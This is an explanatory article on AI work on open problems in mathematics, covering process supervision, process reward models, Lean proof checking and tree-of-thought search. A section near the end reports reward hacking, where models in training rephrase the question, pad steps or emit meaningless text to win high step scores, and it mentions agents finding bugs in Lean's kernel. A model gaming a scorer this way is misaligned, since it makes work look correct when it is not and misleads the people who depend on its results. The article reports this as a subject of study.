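# AI and open problems in mathematics and physics: the evidence so far, and what process supervision and tree-of-thought search contribute

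## What counts as solving an open problem, and how language models reason

By December 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. An open problem is a precisely stated question with no published answer. In September, Terence Tao published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), in which he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, accepted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Two months later, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the prime numbers. The remaining dispute is over how much people helped with such results and which methods of training and search produced them.

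Two methods from research between 2022 and 2025 may partly explain AI results on open problems. Process supervision trains a model by judging each step of its reasoning. Tree-of-thought search has a model try several next steps, extend the promising ones and backtrack from the rest. It helps to establish what a given system achieved before asking how much either method contributed, because "solved" means quite different things in different headlines.

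### Five kinds of achievement

The easiest achievement to measure is a correct answer to a hard question whose answer is already known. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares such contests with chess. The syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and a large archive of past problems is available for training. In research, a statement may be false, beyond all existing methods, or undecidable from the standard axioms.

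The First Proof project comes closer to research. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own work that they have solved but never posted online. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that the second batch tested four AI systems on ten problems. Expert referees passed at least one system on seven of the ten, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. No model could have copied these answers from the internet, so the result is good evidence of research-level skill. However, each contributor already knew that a proof existed and that a working mathematician could find it.

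Finding a forgotten solution is different from solving an open problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 685 of its 1,105 entries were listed as open on October 31, 2025. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A model that searches the literature well can therefore show that listed problems are already solved without proving anything itself. This is useful, since mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that others had already settled, but it is evidence of retrieval. A model can also produce its own proof for a problem that only looked open. Liu gives the example of Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be an exercise from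 China's 2012 team selection test for the Olympiad.

Some problems are solved by finding an object or a better number. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, and the Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, Pavel Voinov and S. Reynolds-Haertle, with help from Claude, announced matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. The smallest was 668. A computer can check that matrix in moments, because it has only 222,778 pairs of rows to compare. Automated search did well on constructions early because they can be checked this quickly. The conjecture covers infinitely many sizes and remains open.

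Proving or refuting a conjecture settles a general statement, and a refutation may consist of a single construction. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first case of a language model resolving a somewhat famous problem to May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant must have a polynomial inverse. In July, Alpöge and Claude found a polynomial map of three-dimensional complex space that has such a determinant but sends different points to the same place, which disproves the conjecture in every dimension from three upward. As Liu notes, experts mostly care about dimension two, where the question is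 still wide open, so calling the conjecture false is accurate but incomplete.

There is the least evidence for AI posing fruitful new questions or building theories. Tao treats theory building as at least as important as problem solving, and as needing its own analysis. Liu's list of the results that drew public attention between May and November 2026 consists almost entirely of proofs, counterexamples and constructions. There is also no settled standard for success. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts a system that starts with all existing mathematics and has to go beyond it with a hypothetical "MathZero" that starts from the foundations alone and has to rediscover the subject. In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues suggest the more practical test of whether a new definition or lemma simplifies separate problems that weren't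 used to generate or score it.

### How a language model works through a problem

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. The function contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Training on text adjusts θ to improve the predictions, and a model with only this training is called a base model.

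A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It helps because each new token depends on all the text so far. If a model has to answer 17 × 24 at once, it must produce 408 without any written working. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add two numbers already in the text. However, the model generates the chain token by token, like any other output, and nothing in that procedure rules out a false step.

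Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding some of its outputs. For a problem x the model generates several solutions y, a scoring rule gives each a reward r, and training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward. In a common and simple version, each solution pushes the parameters in the direction

(r − r̄) ∇ log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that solution, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and r̄ is the average reward across the attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. The two right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and become more probable; the six wrong ones get −0.25 and become less so. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. Reinforcement learning of this kind depends on occasional success,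 which leaves open whether it creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

Outcome supervision scores a solution only by whether its final answer is right. It needs only an answer key, but it gives full reward to a faulty argument that reaches the right answer and none to a thirty-step argument in which one slip near the end makes the answer wrong. Process supervision scores each step and so locates the error. This requires a judge for every step, either a person or a model trained to predict such judgments, and researchers have run experiments on whether the benefit justifies the extra work.

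Open problems make the choice harder because they have no known answers to check against. Answering "true" to a conjecture doesn't solve it without a proof. Liu lists "sparse reward" among the differences between research and competitions, since in research it is hard to tell whether a partial result means anything, or to confirm that a long proof is right throughout. A proof checker helps with part of this. It accepts a proof only if every step holds, so a training program can treat acceptance as the outcome to reward.

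Search uses computation after training to generate many candidates for a problem and choose among them. In its simplest form, best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Tree-of-thought search chooses among partial solutions and has to discard most of them early, because five options at each of twenty steps would produce about 95 trillion complete paths.

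Every search needs a verifier, something that judges whether a step or a solution is correct. It may be a person, a trained model, a scoring program or a proof checker. These differ greatly in reliability, which matters more as a search grows. If one candidate in ten thousand is wrong but passes the verifier, a search over ten candidates will rarely include one, while a search over a million will include about a hundred.

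Many of the systems of 2026 are agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own and use tools such as literature search or a programming environment. The harness is the software around the model that controls what it reads next and which tools it can call. Liu, a developer of several such systems, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a problem on algebraic groups, while Rethlas, a harness that runs GPT-5.5 as a generator and a verifier in a loop, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. This is one of a handful of cases that the developers selected, so it does not show how often the system succeeds. It suggests, however, that the procedure around a model can affect results even without retraining.

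### What a Lean check settles

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file, regardless of where the proof came from or how many failed attempts preceded it.

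The kernel is also software, and in 2026 AI agents proved good at finding bugs in it. Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not yet having seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without explicit instructions. Careless checking is a more ordinary danger. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder axiom, and Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which a weak filter accepted such proofs and a kernel-level check rejected some of them. An invalid step is unlikely in a proof that several independent checkers have accepted.

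People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean compiles the definition anyway, though it would not accept any proof of the claim. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is a worse error, because a valid proof then proves the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants that certified 398 faults, including theorems that hold only because their assumptions can never be met.

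A short statement can also depend on a lot of code. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib when the Xena post appeared. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The relevant definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is indirect, namely that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. The Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because mathematicians had written its formal statement for Mathlib before any proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records.

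A valid Lean proof also does not show that the prose proof published beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem was certified even though the prose proof was wrong. The switch is easy to see in a two-line example but could go unnoticed in a paper of several hundred pages.

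Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, holds that academic mathematics is about understanding and that answers are not its primary value. Tao describes a sequence in which someone generates, verifies and explains a proof, other mathematicians absorb it, and the field works it into its standard theory. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument that gives people no insight is not a proof. That seems too strict a test for whether a problem is still open, because a checked proof settles whether the conjecture is true even if nobody can yet say why.

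The value of formal verification alone depends on what people doubted beforehand. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little lasting value in the 13 million lines of Lean code in which Claude verified Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They give verification a key role in OpenAI's solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, because the prose proof was mostly incomprehensible.

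### Four questions for a claimed solution

A claim to have solved an open problem is much easier to judge if we know what was unknown, what people supplied, what search the system ran, and what checked the result.

What was unknown depends on the exact statement of the problem and the state of the literature, and both can be uncertain. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concerns a problem that an AI system solved on its own. The wording on Bloom's site was vague at the time, and Erdős's intended meaning was unclear. A volunteer with a record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none. Nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists, so a claimant can only report who looked and where.

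Jiang and colleagues assess people's contribution by asking who picked the problem, provided definitions or references, chose among lines of attack, corrected errors and wrote the paper. They reject a simple choice between "human" and "AI". For one paper in arithmetic geometry, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia reportedly generated the mathematical content, and people then rewrote the text and added the introduction. In such a case, "without human intervention" can fairly describe the mathematics but not the whole paper.

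The search question covers the number of attempts, the amount of computing used and the failures. A system that succeeds once in three attempts is far more reliable than one that succeeds once in three thousand, even if both prove the same theorem. Tao complains that developers often leave these figures out, and that they announce successes but not failures.

A proof checker, a scoring program, expert referees or several of these together may check a result. In theoretical physics, researchers more often compare the result with numerical values or with special cases they already understand. Such tests can expose a wrong formula, but agreement at many points is weaker evidence than a proof that the formula always holds.

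Even good answers to all four questions may not show how a model was trained. Tao points out that AI tools reveal little about how they reach their solutions, and that companies keep the inner workings of proprietary models secret. A developer may describe a search in detail but omit how the underlying model learned to reason. Any claim that process supervision produced the ability is then an inference from published experiments on other, mostly older models, because the developer's description is evidence only about the search.

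## Process supervision: the experiments that graded each step

One wrong step can spoil a long argument. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.98, the chance that all 100 steps of a solution are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model can try each step up to three times, a step goes wrong only when all three tries do. The probability of that is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so the whole solution is right more than 99.9% of the time.

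This calculation assumes that errors are independent, the checker is perfect, and every correct step makes progress toward a solution. Real errors are often correlated, since a model that has misunderstood a definition will probably make the same mistake on all three tries. An imperfect checker matters even more. If it accepts half of all wrong steps, the 99.9% falls to about 36%, even if it never rejects a correct one. Correct steps may also make no progress, since a model can write a hundred true statements about prime numbers without getting closer to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

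Lean is a nearly perfect checker, but only for formal proofs. To check ordinary mathematical prose, researchers have mostly trained language models. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the whole. Most research on process supervision is about how to get training labels for a PRM and how far to trust its scores.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

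*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. The team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, they had the model write many solutions and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate the worked solutions that come with the dataset.

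The team also trained reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. The ORM learned from final answers. The PRM learned from 9,856 step labels, which annotators produced by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Without a reward model, the team took a majority vote, choosing the most common final answer. Annotators then checked solutions with correct final answers for errors in reasoning.

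| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

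The two kinds of training produced about equally accurate final answers but differed in the quality of the reasoning. Outcome supervision needed much less human input, a few tokens per problem instead of a full solution. One outcome-trained solution correctly gave 12 as the number of face masks a character uses every two days, but its steps included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy, though. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if we counted only mistakes that both raters flagged, and 31.7% if we counted mistakes that either rater flagged.

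The ORM did almost as well as the PRM, even though it never saw a step label. Its step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer, so an ORM ends up checking steps anyway. They warn that this may hold only for problems where wrong reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. Their best system overall, with 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty reasoning, was trained against an ORM. On short, easy problems, human step labels added little to what a reward model could learn from answers.

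### 800,000 human labels

OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and with harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a model fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4 to generate solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high school competition problems. Human labelers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all of the work, stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

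The team mostly showed labelers solutions that the latest PRM scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, because labeling obvious mistakes wastes time. The PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these solutions. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The finished PRM estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM's top choice had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's top choice and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The PRM also led on 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, with 72.9% compared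 with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the ORM was trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Every reward model was trained on the same solutions, and the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think the 2022 experiment found no such advantage because it had too few step labels. They base this on their own curves, in which a small amount of process supervision matches a large amount of outcome supervision.

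The team kept the generator fixed, trained a PRM to score solutions, and used it to choose among the generator's finished solutions. The 78.2% is therefore evidence about selection. The experiment didn't test whether process supervision teaches models to reason better, though it is often cited as evidence that it does. A PRM can't select a solution that the generator never writes, but this one regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time.

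### Labels from sampled continuations

Paying people to read every step is expensive, and more so as the mathematics gets harder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with sampling. They take a solution up to step sᵢ and have a language model, the completer, finish it N times. If the completions end in the answers a₁, …, a_N and the known right answer is a*, the label for the step is

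soft label(sᵢ) = (number of completions with aⱼ = a*) / N.

A simpler "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion reaches a* and 0 otherwise. If three of N = 8 completions from a step reach a*, the step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. The team trained on hard labels, mainly because they fit into an ordinary language-model training program.

When the resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its choice was correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. When a DeepSeek model generated the solutions, the PRM's lead over the ORM was under two points. Wang and colleagues also trained the generator itself with step rewards, which OpenAI had not done. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training against an ORM achieved most of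 that gain, raising the score to 31.3%.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes an experiment in which labeling nearly a million steps with eight completions each took about 23,040 hours on A100 processors. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search. The program samples completions from the middle of a wrong solution. If any reach the correct answer, the first error is probably in the second half; otherwise, it is probably in the first. Repeating this locates the error in a 64-step solution after about six rounds, instead of the 64 needed to check every step.

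This kind of label measures the completer's chance of success from that point, which can be very different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a correct step leaves the completer with a 5% chance of finishing a hard problem. There is about a 66% chance that all eight completions fail, in which case the step gets the same label as a blunder. *Beyond the First Error* also describes the opposite mistake, in which a wrong step passes because the completer later corrects the error. A step that only restates the question doesn't lower the chance of success, so it can score as well as the key idea.

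### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Some researchers accept that step scores measure chances and ask which chance is worth rewarding. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the probability of reaching the right answer:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the solution so far, a is the next step, V(s) is the chance of success before the step, and Q(s, a) is the chance after it. In reinforcement learning, the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage.

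Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The latest step in the first lowered the chance of success from 60% to 55%, while the latest step in the second raised it from 30% to 50%. If the score is based on Q alone, the search keeps the first, even though its latest step did harm. Adding A to the score rewards the second for its progress and can lead the search to keep it instead. This matters most early on, when it isn't clear which approach will work.

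It also matters whose chance of success we measure. Using the chances of the model in training adds nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes already credits steps in that way. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover, and reward each step with

Q(s, a) under the trained model + α · A(s, a) under the prover,

where α sets the weight of the progress term. The prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak one fails wherever it starts and a strong one succeeds wherever it starts, so in both cases A is close to zero for every step. A convenient choice is the trained model itself with several attempts. If a step raises its chance of success from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds rises from 19% to 34%, which is a clearer signal. With 32 attempts, however, even a step that takes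 the chance from 30% to 50% makes almost no difference, since success is nearly certain either way. In the experiments four attempts worked best for search.

Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1–2% when used as rewards in training. With Google's Gemma models on MATH, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. When the team combined this training with a step-by-step search, a model solved within 16 or 32 attempts many problems that it had failed to solve in 256 beforehand. This is better evidence than PRM800K provided that step rewards can improve the model that writes the solutions. But the models were small (the largest had 27 billion parameters, and the training experiments used models with 2 and 9 billion), and every measurement of progress still required a known answer.

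Setlur and colleagues also argue that a process reward should not mainly measure correctness, because a model may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on its way to an answer. I think their view is reasonable when the reward guides a search that ends with a reliable check.

 A proof of an open problem, however, has to be correct at every step, and a high progress score does not establish that.

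### Noisy labels, unclear steps and models that please the scorer

Early tests of PRMs mostly measured how often they picked a solution with the right final answer, which a PRM can do while judging individual steps poorly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2024) tests the judgment of steps directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by open models to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error, if any, in each solution, and a model under test has to find that error or report that there is none. The model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so it can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

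The Math-Shepherd PRM scored 31.5 out of 100, and a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specially trained to score steps, reached 87.9. Zheng and colleagues also found that right answers become worse evidence of right reasoning as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. Sampled labels count a completion as a success whenever its answer is right, so they become less reliable on harder problems, where a good step scorer would be most useful.

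*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares PRMs trained on sampled labels, another model's judgments and human labels. On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best result with the least data, and sampled labels gave the worst with the most. When the PRMs instead had to choose the best of eight solutions, scored by final answer, the ranking reversed. This is what we should expect if PRMs trained on sampled labels learn to predict success. A team that compares PRMs only on final answers could easily pick the one that is worst at finding mistakes.

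Steps are also hard to define. Many programs split a solution at blank lines, but some models put one after every short remark while others fit several deductions into a paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions into steps again before annotation began. They asked the experts to mark only the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution gets x = 2 where it should get x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce wrong values. Even with reference solutions, the experts disagreed so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions they were annotating.

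Finding the first error in a chain of reasoning can be harder than classifying individual steps. In a test on 100 synthetic chains, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that the strongest model, Gemini 3.1, classified steps with an accuracy of 0.941 but located the first unsupported step with an accuracy of 0.825. Checking a proof requires locating that step, because everything after it may depend on it.

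A scorer's mistakes do more damage once a program searches or trains for high scores. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a solution that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5. No number satisfies this, but the PRM gave the step a score of 0.973, and the search continued from it to a wrong answer. A model in training can learn to produce such overrated steps systematically, which is called reward hacking. Setlur and colleagues saw this when they rewarded steps by a strong prover's absolute chance of success from that point. The model learned to rephrase the question over and over, because the prover could still solve it afterward.

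*Stop Summation* (2025) documents three further cases. When the training program added up step scores, the model wrote more and more steps of preliminary thinking and fewer that attempted the solution. Another way of comparing solutions penalized longer ones, and the model put everything into a single step, which left the PRM no sequence of steps to grade. In the third case, the model wrote meaningless text and stopped. The PRM gave this text a high score because its input included only the text so far, not whether anything followed. The proposed remedies are to score a solution by its weakest step instead of the sum, and to add a reward for the right final answer. The second is not available for an open problem. DeepSeek cited reward hacking among its reasons for giving up on PRMs in its R1 model, though it later trained a grader for whole proofs.

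### Step scorers on unfamiliar mathematics

PRMs learned from problems with known answers. Math-Shepherd's formula contains the answer, and OpenAI gave its labelers the final answers to help them resolve misunderstandings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that learned verification can add detail to a training target "without changing where the target ultimately originates". A PRM might still learn to check deductions in general and apply that skill to new mathematics, but this has to be tested.

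The labeling rules are one reason to doubt that these scorers would judge research well. Under PRM800K's instructions, labelers mark a correct step as negative if it contains computations that are hard to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, similarly counts a step as bad if checking it requires detailed calculations or obscure references. Such rules make sense for exam problems, where a sudden leap is usually unjustified. In research, the decisive step may well be a long calculation or an appeal to an obscure theorem, and a scorer trained under these rules would tend to give it a low score.

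Tests on harder problems support the doubt, at least for the older kind of PRM. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent olympiads and similar contests, and most asked for a proof or another open-ended response. The open PRM that did best on ProcessBench scored 78.3 there at finding the first error, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, where GPT-5 scored about 70. Weak verifiers failed mainly by marking nearly every step correct, so a search that relied on them would accept almost anything.

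Newer PRMs write a rationale for each step before labeling it, an approach that *PRO-Step* (2026) credits to GenPRM, a 2025 model. Writing a rationale lets the checker use more computation on a difficult step, which may also be why general reasoning models did so well on ProcessBench. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains PRMs of this kind without an answer key. A language model checks each of about 64,000 solutions, up to 16 times in some versions, and the program chooses a check that agrees with the majority. But if the model misunderstands a piece of mathematics in the same way every time, the majority will be wrong too.

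The most informative recent experiment, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), takes its step labels from Lean. Claude models wrote proofs in which every sentence was paired with a line of Lean. The models never saw Lean's output, so their mistakes were genuine failed attempts. Lean located the first failing line, and another model call classified the failure as an error in the mathematics or only in the code. This method needed no human annotation or final answer, and it produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs. The team then trained a small model (4 billion parameters) to read only the prose, reason about it and label each step. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K.

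| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| 4B model trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

The figures for Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded proofs for olympiad-level problems, measure verdicts on whole solutions, and guessing would score about 50. The model trained on PRM800K nearly matches the large commercial models on ProcessBench, where most problems have short answers, but it is only a little better than guessing on olympiad proofs. When choosing the best of several proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems, it stayed close to chance, while the model trained on LeanPRM chose better as the number of proofs grew. Training on PRM800K therefore transferred poorly from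 checking answer-based solutions to checking proofs, even within competition mathematics.

Lean's labels are also inexact when attached to prose. In an audit of the unfiltered data, Claude Opus 5 found no mistake in 20 of 47 proofs labeled incorrect. Many had failed because of problems with the code, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the error types where this was most common. Even in the two largest types they kept, Claude rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound.

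The commercial models do much better, but their accuracy is still low for a search that produces mostly wrong proofs. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 judged whole solutions with about 90% accuracy. Suppose a verifier is right about 90% of valid proofs and 90% of invalid ones, and one candidate proof in a hundred is valid. Per hundred candidates, it will accept on average 0.9 valid proofs and 9.9 invalid ones, so only about one in 12 accepted proofs will be valid. Checking each proof several times helps only if the checks don't all make the same errors.

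All of these benchmarks use problems that had already been solved, mostly from competitions. There is very little published evidence on research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a prompted language model, with no PRM training, on 21 proofs connected with the First Proof project. Experts had judged 10 of them invalid. When the model read each proof as a whole, it caught 8 of the 10. The two it missed contained false claims about unfamiliar mathematics, written in a way that looked rigorous.

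Sun then required the model to expand every step, list the earlier statements and outside theorems it relied on, and support each outside theorem with a proof or an exact citation. Any step it couldn't justify stayed open, and a proof with open steps did not pass. This procedure rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those 3 used a subgroup of a Lie group (a kind of continuous symmetry group). Specialists in that area assume such groups are linear without saying so, but the model didn't recognize the convention and wouldn't add the assumption.

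A sample of 21 hand-picked proofs is too small and selective to show how often either error would occur in practice. The results suggest that careful step checking can work on research-level proofs without a PRM trained on labeled steps, and that its mistakes come from gaps in the model's knowledge of a field. Such gaps would be damaging on an open problem, because a search that prunes every step it can't justify may discard the unfamiliar idea that the proof needs.

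## Tree of Thoughts: searching over partial solutions

Step scores can also guide a search by showing which partial solutions are worth continuing. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a search using GPT-4 to both write and score the steps, with no extra training. A model that writes a single chain of thought builds on its first step even if that step is bad. Best-of-N avoids this only by starting over, which discards good early steps along with bad ones.

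### The algorithm and a worked puzzle

The user first decides what counts as a "thought". It should be small enough that the model can suggest several sensible alternatives, and large enough that the model can judge whether it helps. In a crossword a thought is one word, and in an arithmetic puzzle it is one equation. The breadth-first version of the algorithm then works like this:

1. Start with a set of partial solutions that contains only the problem.
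2. Have the model propose several next thoughts for each partial solution, and append each proposal to make a new partial solution.
3. Have the model score the new partial solutions, either one at a time or by voting among them.
4. Keep the best b, discard the rest, and go back to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

A depth-first version follows the most promising thought until it reaches a solution or a position that the model rates as hopeless. In the latter case, the program prunes that branch, returns to the previous position and tries the next thought. Only this version backtracks in the strict sense, because the breadth-first version keeps b alternatives open but never returns to one it has discarded.

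In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought combines two of the remaining numbers, so a solution takes three steps. Part of the tree could look like this:

| Step | Thought | Numbers left | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible: prune |
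| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Maybe: keep |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | Impossible: prune |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | Sure: keep |
| 3, from 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

The solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Starting with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so a single chain that began that way would already have failed. The model tries a few combinations and checks whether the remaining numbers are too large or too small, without having to prove that 24 is out of reach.

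### What the 2023 experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles that people find relatively hard. The model judged each partial solution three times.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote among 100 chains | 9% |
| 100 chains, counting a puzzle as solved if any chain is right | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping 1 partial solution | 45% |
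| Tree search, keeping 5 partial solutions | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, which explains why comparing several openings helped so much. The 49% is the fairest figure to compare with tree search's 74%, because anyone can check an answer to this puzzle with arithmetic.

The creative writing task was to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of four given, unrelated sentences. The model wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from it and voted again. This is closer to doing best-of-five twice than to searching a deep tree. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the passages at 7.56 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.93 for those from a single chain. Human readers preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the rest about equal.

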